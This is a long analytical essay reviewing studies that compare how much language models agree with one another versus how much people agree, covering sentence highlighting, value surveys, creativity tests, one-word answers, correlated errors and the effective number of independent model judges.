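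A direct test would ask many models to answer each survey item once, as themselves, without a role or an imagined situation. It would then compare agreement between pairs of models with agreement between pairs of people on each item. Much of the data may already exist, because *Do LLMs Have Values?* also recorded each model's answers under a neutral prompt. A fair analysis would pair models only with those from other developers, because its 106 models include many versions of Qwen and Llama.

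*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with 45,983 answers that leading economists gave to 885 propositions, about 52 per proposition. The models usually leaned the same way as the economists but did worse on propositions where the economists disagreed with one another. The most useful figure would be how often the models agree with one another on those propositions.

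## On open tasks, do models agree more than people do?

Two people who answer a two-option survey question at random match half the time. They are much less likely to match by chance when they have to name a tree, think of a use for a brick or pick out the important sentences in an article. Open tasks therefore leave models much more room to exceed the human baseline than the clear moral items that Machidon and colleagues chose.

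The hard part is deciding what counts as the same answer. Two people who both write "oak" match, but two paragraphs of advice never match word for word. Researchers have counted shared sentences, used software to measure similarity of meaning, and asked a language model which values a text expresses. The level of agreement expected by chance differs between these methods and is rarely zero.

### Which sentences matter?

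Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared people and models on the same scale without recruiting participants. They used 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes in 120 web documents, on a highlighting platform that one of the two researchers runs. They gave 18 models from 11 companies the same documents as numbered sentences, and each model ranked every sentence by importance.

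A model's choice is the top fifth of its ranking, which gives b sentences. Readers who had marked fewer than b sentences in a document did not count for that document, and a random draw cut the others down to b. The measure for any two parties is then

excess agreement = (sentences both chose − number expected from position and length) / b

To find the expected number of matches, the researchers repeatedly replaced each chosen sentence with a random one of similar length and position in the document, then counted them.

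Without this correction, the measure would mostly reflect a shared preference for certain parts of an article. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 62.3% of their choices, compared with the 42.0% expected from position and length alone. Two readers shared 29.2%, compared with an expected 25.2%. In a typical document, where each party picks 14 sentences out of 70, the two models share 2.8 more sentences than expected and two readers share 0.6 more. The correction seems to work, because random selections score almost exactly zero, as do pairs of older summarising methods that do not use language models.

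| Who is compared | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and a second call to GPT-5.4 | 0.272 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| Two frontier models (median pair) | 0.164 |
| Any two of the 18 models (median pair) | 0.093 |
| Two small models (median pair) | 0.041 |
| Two readers | 0.040 |

The median pair of models agrees more than twice as much as two readers, who score 0.040, and the pair from rival companies agrees five times as much. Of the 153 pairs of models, 99 have intervals entirely above the readers' interval, while 28 score below the readers. Newer models also agree more with each other, with a score of 0.056 for two models from 2024 and 0.178 for two from 2026. However, the newer models in the sample are more often closed frontier models, so age may not be the reason.

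### A sharper cut and a shared instruction

The procedure favours the models, because each model keeps its top b sentences while a reader keeps a random b of all the sentences they marked. The median reader had marked about one and a half times as many sentences as needed. To correct for this, Nakayashiki and Watanabe took as many of each model's top sentences as a particular reader had marked, then drew b of them at random. Agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.203 to 0.122, and its margin over agreement between two readers halved from 0.163 to 0.082.

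Readers who marked only slightly more than needed lose few marks in the random draw, so they offer a cleaner comparison. When both readers in a pair had marked at most a quarter more than needed, their agreement was 0.054, compared with 0.204 for pairs of models. This comparison covers only 37 documents, but the gap is nearly as large as the original one.

A second difference, which is harder to remove, is that every model received the same instruction while the readers received none. The readers may have had different goals, such as collecting quotations or looking for a fact. To see how much the goal matters, Nakayashiki and Watanabe asked a model to predict what a reader would highlight instead of ranking sentences by importance. Its choices under the two goals agreed 39% as much as two sets of choices under the same goal. When the instruction was reworded but the goal stayed the same,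 the figure was 91%. The model also matched real readers slightly less well under the new goal, so some of the drop may come from doing the task worse.

If different goals reduced agreement between two models by the same proportion, and if both corrections could be multiplied, agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 would be 0.122 × 0.39 = 0.048, which is inside the readers' interval of 0.029 to 0.052. By this rough calculation, sharper cuts and a common goal could account for most of the difference.

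People might agree more if they received the models' instruction, but nobody has asked readers of these documents to rank sentences by importance. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a 1961 experiment by Rath, Resnick and Savage in which people asked to select sentences chose different ones from each other and from their own earlier selections. They also cite a study by Gilardi and colleagues, who gave crowd workers, trained annotators and a language model the same written rules for labelling texts. The model's labels were more consistent than those of either group of people, but the model's figure came from two runs of one model, while the human figures came from pairs of different people. Shared instructions evidently don't make people agree with each other as much as a model agrees with itself, but the study doesn't show whether people agree more or less than two different models do.

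The sample of readers is also narrow. Only 19% of the highlight sets were large enough to include, all come from one platform, and a few enthusiastic users may have made many of them.

### Do the models have a taste of their own?

Across 71 documents, the two rival models agreed with each other at 0.199, while two readers agreed at 0.036. Agreement with readers on the same documents was 0.032 for GPT-5.4, 0.021 for the median model, and 0.047 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest of the 18 models. None of the 18 clearly agreed with readers more than another reader did, nor did any of four models released after the analysis.

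These numbers are low partly because individual readers are hard to predict. When the researchers used the combined choices of six readers to predict another reader's, agreement reached only 0.056. This is roughly the best anyone could do knowing the crowd's favourite sentences but nothing about the individual.

Models could therefore agree with each other far more than with readers even if all of them were aiming at the crowd's favourites. Suppose that each model finds these favourites with accuracy c, and that its other choices are random among sentences of similar position and length. Then

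agreement between a model and a reader = c × 0.056

agreement between two models = c² × s

where s is the score that the list of favourites would get when compared with itself. Position and length would account for perhaps 40% of that overlap, as they do for the two models, so s is about 0.6. For an agreement of 0.199 between two models, c must be √(0.199/0.6) = 0.58, which predicts agreement with readers of 0.032. This is exactly GPT-5.4's figure. For the median pair of models, at 0.093, the prediction is 0.022, and the median model scores 0.021.

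So the results are consistent with models imperfectly picking out what readers as a group prefer, without the models sharing a taste that readers lack. This doesn't prove that explanation, because the ceiling of 0.056 comes from only 15 documents. If a larger crowd's favourites predicted readers' preferences better, the calculation would predict more agreement with readers than the models achieve, and a slant shared by the models could explain the gap.

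### Everyday requests in five countries

The sentences a person highlights reveal little about their values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that stress-tested model specifications, studies values directly. It introduced a collection of human preferences called Community Alignment and began with a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers compared these people with 21 models on 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom."

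For 70% of the requests, the possible replies differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in decisions.

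People chose one of four short replies. Two represented opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default reply of the model Llama 3.3 70B. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of these values. The models wrote their own replies, and GPT-4o classified which way each one leaned by comparing it with the balanced reply.

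In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, while people's scores spread in every direction around the middle. Zhang and colleagues report that the models' scores align with only 41% of human preferences. This figure is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions, so it is not a rate of agreement. Adding another model could raise the 41% but not lower it, because the lowest model scores can only fall or stay the same.

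People's scores are also very noisy because each is based on few answers. Each person saw 20 of the 60 requests, about seven per dimension. The main analysis left out every choice of Llama's default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. That leaves about three scored choices per dimension for an American and five for an Indian.

Suppose everyone had identical preferences and picked each of the three remaining replies a third of the time. The standard deviation would be 0.41 for a single choice, 0.24 for an average of three choices, and 0.18 for an average of five. Chance alone would put 14% to 16% of these people in each of the four corners of the chart. A model's score averages about 21 requests per dimension, which would reduce the standard deviation from chance to 0.09.

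The share of the human spread that is noise depends on the spread's total size. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, for example, sampling error of this kind would make up between 53% and 89% of the variance. Splitting each person's choices in half and correlating the halves would give a better estimate.

Noise can't explain why the models are off-centre, but the scoring may explain some of it. GPT-4o judged which of two replies was more secular-rational, and recorded a tie only if its probabilities for the two were exactly equal. A reply that leaned slightly secular-rational would usually score 1, the same as a strongly secular-rational one, whereas people could choose a balanced reply and score 0.5.

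Leaving out the default reply also removed much of the evidence that people like what models write. Llama's replies mostly leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and Americans chose them far more often than the 25% expected by chance. Including these choices shifts people's scores towards self-expression, although many people remain on the survival side. People may have chosen these replies for their style rather than their values.

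The same percentages imply that two Americans would choose the same reply at least 42% of the time (0.61² + 3 × 0.13²), and two Indians at least 26%. Models have no comparable figure because they never chose among the four replies. Asking them to choose would allow a much fairer comparison.

The models' uniformity also depended on how the researchers asked. In Hindi, some models' replies shifted towards traditional and survival values. When the researchers asked a model for four replies representing diverse values, the share of sets of four with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. The models can evidently express these values, but seldom do by default in English.

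### Creativity tests

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three tests to 102 people recruited online and seven models from different developers, with nearly the same instructions for both groups. The tasks were to list creative uses for an object such as a fork, to write a chain of up to 20 words in which each word suggests the next, and to name ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

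The researchers compared answers by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They defined the distance between two respondents as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

| Test | Distance between two models | Distance between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Uses of an object, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
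| Chain of words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individual models were about as original as individual people, but their answers were much more alike. Part of this similarity came from phrasing. The models at first described uses at greater length than people did, so Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the lengths were similar, then repeated the analysis with one-word uses only. They emphasise that models were still more alike than people, but the difference in similarity fell by about half, from 0.279 to 0.142.

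The number of uses each respondent lists could also affect measured similarity. If the embedding of a list behaves roughly like an average of its items, longer lists will look more alike, just as averages over larger groups of people do. For example, suppose any two uses have a similarity of 0.15, whether they come from the same respondent or different ones. Two lists of five would then have a distance of about 0.53, and two lists of ten about 0.36, although the ideas are equally varied. Matching the length of each use doesn't correct for this.

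This problem can't affect the test that asks for ten unrelated words, because everyone lists ten. The difference there is 0.154, which is good evidence that these seven models were more alike than people. Human answers collected in person around 2022 were about as varied as the new ones, so participants secretly using chatbots probably didn't distort the result. Prompting the models to be creative, with the promise of $200 for the best score, raised the distance between them on the uses test only to 0.576.

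Newer models appear to be even more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the uses test, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 more varied requests from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. They collected no new human answers. They also did not control for response length, so a change in how models write could explain some of the trend.

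Similarity of meaning is hard to interpret without a human figure for comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same open request. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but answers to the same request are more similar partly because they share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. These answers had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the low end of the range between models.

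Some convergence remained after this stricter comparison. Answers in the original study had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as the answers with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. However, the river is also an old human cliché, and neither study asked people for a metaphor.

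### Naming a tree

One-word answers avoid most of these problems, because a program can check whether two words are identical. *The One-Word Census* compares models with American students in 20 of its 96 categories. In those 20, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers.

These shares set bounds on how often two answers match. If the models' top answer has an average share of 69%, two model answers drawn at random must match at least 0.69² = 48% of the time, or about 46% after removing matches between a model and itself. Two people can't match more than 36% of the time, because the rate of matching can never exceed the share of the most common answer. Models therefore agree more often than people do by at least ten percentage points, and probably by much more. Both groups answered on request, so the difference can't be explained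 by only the models having a task. However, people had to list as many examples as they could, while models gave just one.

With one vote per model, the models' most common answer matched people's in only 5 of 14 categories, although 92% of the votes went to a word that at least one person had also given. Asked for a country, 66% of the students named their own, the United States. The models, which have no home country to think of first, named it in only two of 820 answers. Differences between people's lives probably produce much of the variety in their answers on such tasks, and the students' lives were more alike than those of a worldwide sample would be.

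The wording of a question affects how much models agree. When the prompt asked for a gemstone, 30% of the models' answers were "diamond", but when it asked for a precious stone, 88% were. Asking for something unusual didn't make the answers much more varied. Of 44 models asked for an unusual fruit, 44% answered "durian".

### From trees to values

The four human comparisons have different weaknesses:

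| Study | Did people and models do the same task? | How the study compares answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nakayashiki and Watanabe | No, only the models had an instruction | Shared sentences beyond position and length |
| Zhang and colleagues | No, people chose replies and models wrote them | GPT-4o's judgment of the values expressed |
| Wenger and Kenett | Nearly | Distance between embeddings |
| *The One-Word Census* | Nearly, but people listed several words | Identical words |

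Models' answers are more alike than people's in all four comparisons, and no single flaw can explain every result. The evidence is strongest for the ten unrelated words and the one-word answers, where the tasks are most similar. These tasks also have the least to do with values.

If two people are asked to name a tree and one says oak and the other birch, each would accept the other's answer. Two readers who highlight different sentences might well accept each other's choices too. Low human agreement on such tasks shows that different things come to mind first, but people who give different answers to a question about euthanasia usually think the other answer is wrong. People and models may therefore differ in what comes to mind and still endorse the same answers.

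The process that makes models alike might also apply to moral questions. *The One-Word Census* found that, before post-training, three open models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. Training the largest of them on example answers then raised the share of its replies that matched the most common answer from 23% to 54%. If post-training also concentrates a model's answers to moral questions on whatever was already most likely, different models will tend to give the same verdicts. But developers also deliberately train their models on moral questions, perhaps in different ways. In the study by Pothugunta and Lalor, models agreed with one another less than people did on survey questions about ethical values.

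Advice involves both kinds of agreement. What comes to mind first matters because someone who asks a chatbot how to handle a quarrel may never hear the options it leaves out. A direct test would have people and models each write one reply to the same request, and have raters who don't know the source classify what each reply recommends. Before their main survey, Zhang and colleagues asked about 200 people in each of the five countries to write their preferred replies to four requests. Researchers could give models the same four requests and compare their replies with people's.

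## What follows if models agree more than people do?

Models agree with each other more than people do on some open tasks, such as naming a tree, and slightly more on the moral verdicts that Machidon and colleagues collected. There are at least three possible explanations. Models may repeat what most people say, they may depart from it in the same way, or they may hold the same views as people but make fewer slips.

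### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Two models | A model and a person | Items that split people almost evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models repeat the human majority | Agree more than two people | Agree more than two people | All models take the slightly larger side |
| Models share a departure | Agree more than two people | Agree less than if the models followed the majority | Models agree, often on the smaller side |
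| Models are only less noisy | Agree more than two people who each answer once | Agree at a rate between the other two | Models split where people hold settled, opposing views |

To see how noise works, suppose that people and models share one view of every yes/no item, but people answer against that view 20% of the time and models 5%. Two people then agree 68% of the time, two models 90.5%, and a model and a person 77%. If each person answered many times and the researcher kept the most frequent answer, the gap would disappear.

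Average agreement with people does not distinguish the explanations well. On items that split people 70 to 30, two people agree 58% of the time. If all models take the minority side on the same 20 of 100 such items and the majority side on the rest, they agree with a random person 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). They therefore look closer to people than people are to one another, even though they all side with the minority on a fifth of the items.

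### Do models depart from the majority together?

A more direct test is to count the items on which two models both disagree with most people. If each model disagrees with the human majority on 20 of 100 yes/no items, and their disagreements are unrelated, both will disagree with it on about 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 items, and rarely on more than 7. If both disagree with it on 15, they probably have something in common that leads them away from the majority.

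In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) turned this comparison into a score called error consistency, which Goel and colleagues later built on. The two models depart from the majority together on 15 items and both follow it on 75, so they match on 90. If their departures were unrelated, they would match on 68, so the score is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image-recognition networks with people on three sets of altered pictures. On all three sets, the networks' errors coincided with one another more than people's did, but on two of them they hardly coincided with people's errors. This pattern would result if the networks departed from people in the same way.

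Departures can also coincide because some items are more contested than others. Suppose each model's 20 departures all fall among the same 40 contested items. Each model then departs on half of these, and unrelated choices would produce 10 joint departures instead of 4. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 models departed from the human answer on 38 items of one test, when independence predicts fewer than one. It notes that differences in difficulty could also cause such clustering. The test for convergence therefore needs to compare items on which people are about equally divided.

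Two models can also appear to depart from the human majority together because a study asked too few people to identify that majority reliably. If the public splits 60 to 40 on an item and a study asks three people, the smaller side wins the vote 35% of the time. Two models that both agree with the public's majority will then seem to depart from it together. With 100 people per item, the smaller side wins only about 2% of the time.

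Models may also share a habit, such as favouring the first option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for this by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions it got wrong, which preserves its habits. GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model both failed 15 difficult science questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them, or 67%, compared with 31% after shuffling. This suggests that shared habits don't fully explain the agreement, but 15 questions is a very small sample.

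*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a stronger test. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using 1,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people. The models' departures from the majority label correlated with one another at 0.39 on average. When Kohli shuffled each model's departures among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the correlation fell to 0.06, so contested items explain little of the original correlation.

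All nine models disagreed with the human label on 51 items, and about half of their wrong labels on these items were "contradiction". Kohli gave the models the technical terms for the three labels instead of the plainer wording common in crowdsourcing, such as "definitely not true". Some of these shared errors may therefore occur because the models interpret the word "contradiction" in the same way.

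### Evidence from tasks with a reference answer

In the tutoring study by Cohn and colleagues, kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between models, but only 0.524 to 0.597 between a model and the reference labels that the two researchers agreed on after discussion. These figures imply that each model disagreed with the reference labels on roughly 30 of the 100 excerpts, and that two models gave the same label on about 85.

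This is enough to estimate how often two models depart from the reference together. If they do so on J excerpts, both follow the reference on 40 + J, and their labels can match on at most J more. For 85 matches, J must be at least about 22, while independent departures would give 9. The models also tended to err in the same direction: whatever the reference label was, their most common mistake was to diagnose a gap in the student's understanding. In one case, a student's answer was cut off partway and the researchers made no diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a gap.

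Less noise alone would not produce these numbers. Kappa was 0.588 between the two researchers and about 0.77 between models, so the geometric-mean check for a shared answer key predicts √(0.588 × 0.77) = 0.67 between a model and a person. The models scored lower than that against the agreed reference, even though it should contain less noise than one researcher's labels. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which raters judged whether later papers had answered certain research questions in astronomy. Kappa was 0.17 between two people and 0.60 between frontier models. The same calculation predicts 0.32 between a model and a person, but the five models tested scored 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional annotator. With two people and 90 items, this shortfall could be due to chance.

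The similar pattern for school lessons in *Knowledge without Wisdom* is harder to interpret because the experts watched videos of the lessons, while the models read transcripts. Anything visible only on video would lower agreement between models and experts without affecting agreement among models.

The largest study of shared mistakes is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It looked at exam questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often their wrong answers matched. This excludes agreement that comes from both models being right.

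| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different developers. However, the study had no human test-takers for comparison, and random guessing is a weak baseline because tempting wrong answers attract people too.

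Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and the remainders correlated at about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies. Noise in the human ratings may account for part of this correlation, because the same noise enters every model's remainder.

In other studies, models agree with each other little or no more than people do. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three models rated the stance of 200 texts, and the average correlation was 0.77 between people and 0.79 between models. The study of moralising texts by Becker and colleagues is another example.

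But models can depart from human judgments in the same way even when they don't agree with each other more than people do. The models in that study labelled 59% of the texts as moralising, compared with 38% for experts and 23 to 24% for students. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), models that graded answers to riddles agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. Yet the models shared about two thirds of their errors, and they often rejected valid answers that differed from the expected one. Researchers who stop once they find equal agreement among models and people will miss such patterns.

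### Finding the cause

Joint departures show that models have something in common, but not what it is. Overlapping training text, similar post-training and training on another model's output would all produce them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also lists the properties of the items and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. In its estimation tasks, removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers hardly changed the models' average error per item.

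On the Hugging Face questions, Kim and colleagues found that the rate of matching wrong answers was about 40% for models of average accuracy that shared neither a developer nor an architecture. Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the similarity therefore can't come from the peculiarities of one company's training, but methods that all companies use remain a possible cause.

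A better approach is to compare base models, which have had only pre-training, with post-trained versions of the same models. If base models from different developers already differ from the human majority in the same way, the likely source is the text they learned from. If these shared differences become common only after post-training, then post-training is probably responsible.

Existing comparisons cover parts of this design. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 survey questions about economics. The models answered as interviewees, and the base models came closer to the spread of people's answers in every comparison. Post-training evidently narrows the range of answers that one model gives, but the study did not examine whether it also makes different models give the same answers.

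Models share some answers even before post-training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* compared the metaphors that three base models produced most often when given a prompt that began like a helpful assistant's reply. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama most often compared time to a river, while OLMo and Qwen most often compared it to a thief.

The study's conclusion that post-training can't introduce new shared answers is less secure. A model didn't learn to compare time to a sandwich from one training example, but it did from five to seven copies of that example. If several developers repeatedly train their models to give the same moral answer, they could presumably make that answer common among models even if it was rare in the original text.

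Researchers could test the effect of data directly by training two models in the same way on text that doesn't overlap. They could also post-train copies of one base model on ratings from different groups of people. Adding another model's output to the training text of only one copy would show how much that output contributes to agreement.

### How many independent models are there?

When models share departures, twenty models provide less evidence than twenty independent respondents. If any two of n respondents correlate at ρ, the variance of their average answer is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single respondent. For independent respondents it would be 1/n. The group is therefore worth

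effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent respondents, a formula that comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Twenty models that correlate at 0.5 count as 20 / 10.5 = 1.9. A hundred such models count as 1.98, and no number of them can exceed 1/ρ, or 2. A study that treats the twenty as independent will report confidence intervals about 3.2 times too narrow.

This formula should use the correlation between models' departures from the human majority, because the correlation between their answers would also reflect beliefs that nearly everyone shares. Kohli's nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they contradicted the human majority on 9% of items. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts that checked product descriptions counted as 2.6 independent judges. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across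 families, so adding models from other families helps more than adding prompts, but the benefit is limited.

People aren't fully independent by this measure either, because they depart from the majority more often on contested items. Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random, and these counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges across three sets of sentences. Nine people would count as about 3.9 to 5.5, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models.

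The correction matters when models are used as evidence for something beyond themselves, such as whether an answer is correct or how a new model would answer. It isn't needed to describe the advice now available. If the twenty most popular assistants all recommend keeping a promise, their users will get that advice, however few independent sources it has.

### Do these results carry over to values?

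When models all depart from the correct answer to an exam question, they share a mistake. The test works the same way on moral questions, but its result doesn't show whether the models or the human majority are right. The majority may be wrong, and the models might depart from it together because they all reject a popular prejudice.

The figures published by Machidon and colleagues allow a rough version of the test for moral verdicts. Each frontier model departed from the annotators' majority on about 57 of 500 items, and two models gave the same verdict on 91.2% of items. Since each item had only two possible verdicts, two models must have both departed from the majority on about 35 items, compared with the 6 or 7 expected if their departures were independent.

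Contested items could explain this overlap, even though it looks like strong evidence of a shared departure. The annotators' agreement implies that they split two to one on about 89 items. If all 57 of each model's departures fell among those 89, the models would share about 36 by chance, almost exactly the number observed. If many departures fell on items where the three annotators were unanimous, chance would produce far fewer joint departures. Counting joint departures separately for unanimous and divided items would largely settle whether chance explains the overlap, although three annotators are too few to establish what most people think.

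Models may also differ more on values than on labelling tasks, because developers have similar reasons to make their models good at exams but may make different choices about how they handle moral questions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found systematic differences between developers in how their models weigh moral concerns such as loyalty, and found that each major developer's more capable models were further from the human baseline. The study used few questions and one sample of people, and its author regards the findings as preliminary. If later studies confirm them, models from different companies could move away from people without moving towards one another.

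### Two opposite mistakes

Convergence among models can matter even if people also agree on most items, because the models' extra agreement may be concentrated on the disputed ones. Suppose that nine items in ten split people 95 to 5, and the tenth splits them 55 to 45. If models are unanimous on every disputed item but agree as often as people on the rest, overall agreement is 91.5% for models and 86.5% for people. The gap is only five points, but on a disputed item several models would all give the same answer, while two people would disagree about half the time.

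Models can agree more than people do without sharing a system of values. Agreement can also be higher because the models choose the most common human answer, because their answers vary less at random, or because they interpret a word in the instructions the same way. A shared value system should push answers in the same direction on many items that involve the same value, including newly written ones, and the effect should persist when the wording changes.

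Relying on one study could easily give the wrong idea of how much models value autonomy. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that autonomy made up 22.3% of the values that models mentioned when explaining their verdicts on everyday dilemmas, compared with 5.5% for people. But in the clinical cases of Chandak and colleagues, all twelve models gave autonomy less weight than the median physician did. The studies used different models, cases and human samples, and mentioning a value is not the same as acting on it. Even so, the two results don't fit the simple view that models value autonomy more than people do.

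### Is human agreement the right standard?

One objection to the human baseline is that people are not independent either. They grow up with the same stories, copy one another and share biases. If models agree only as much as people do, they may still have inherited those biases.

Forecasting offers some evidence that models learn human errors from human text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The direction of the models' errors varied by topic much as human forecasters' errors had before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87. That figure rests on only five topics, so the evidence is weak.

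The objection is right if the purpose is to find the truth. Several respondents provide more evidence than one only if their errors are at least partly independent, and matching the human baseline does not guarantee that. Kohli therefore also compared the models with a simulated panel of independent judges that had the models' error rates at each level of human disagreement. The panel's majority vote would have been right on about 94% of the sentence pairs, while the real models' vote was right on 72%.

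Human agreement, including agreement that comes from shared biases, is the right baseline for measuring what changes when people consult models instead of each other. Someone who asks three friends about a quarrel already gets overlapping advice, so the comparison should test whether advice from three models would overlap more. That baseline should come from the people whose advice the models replace, who may be more alike than a random sample of the public.

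People may also learn from models, which would change the baseline. If many survey respondents have discussed the questions with a chatbot, human agreement will rise and the models' excess agreement will shrink, even though the models are no less uniform. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than the eventual outcomes would explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and its forecasters were unusually skilled. Human answers collected before chatbots became common avoid this problem but become less representative of current opinion each year.
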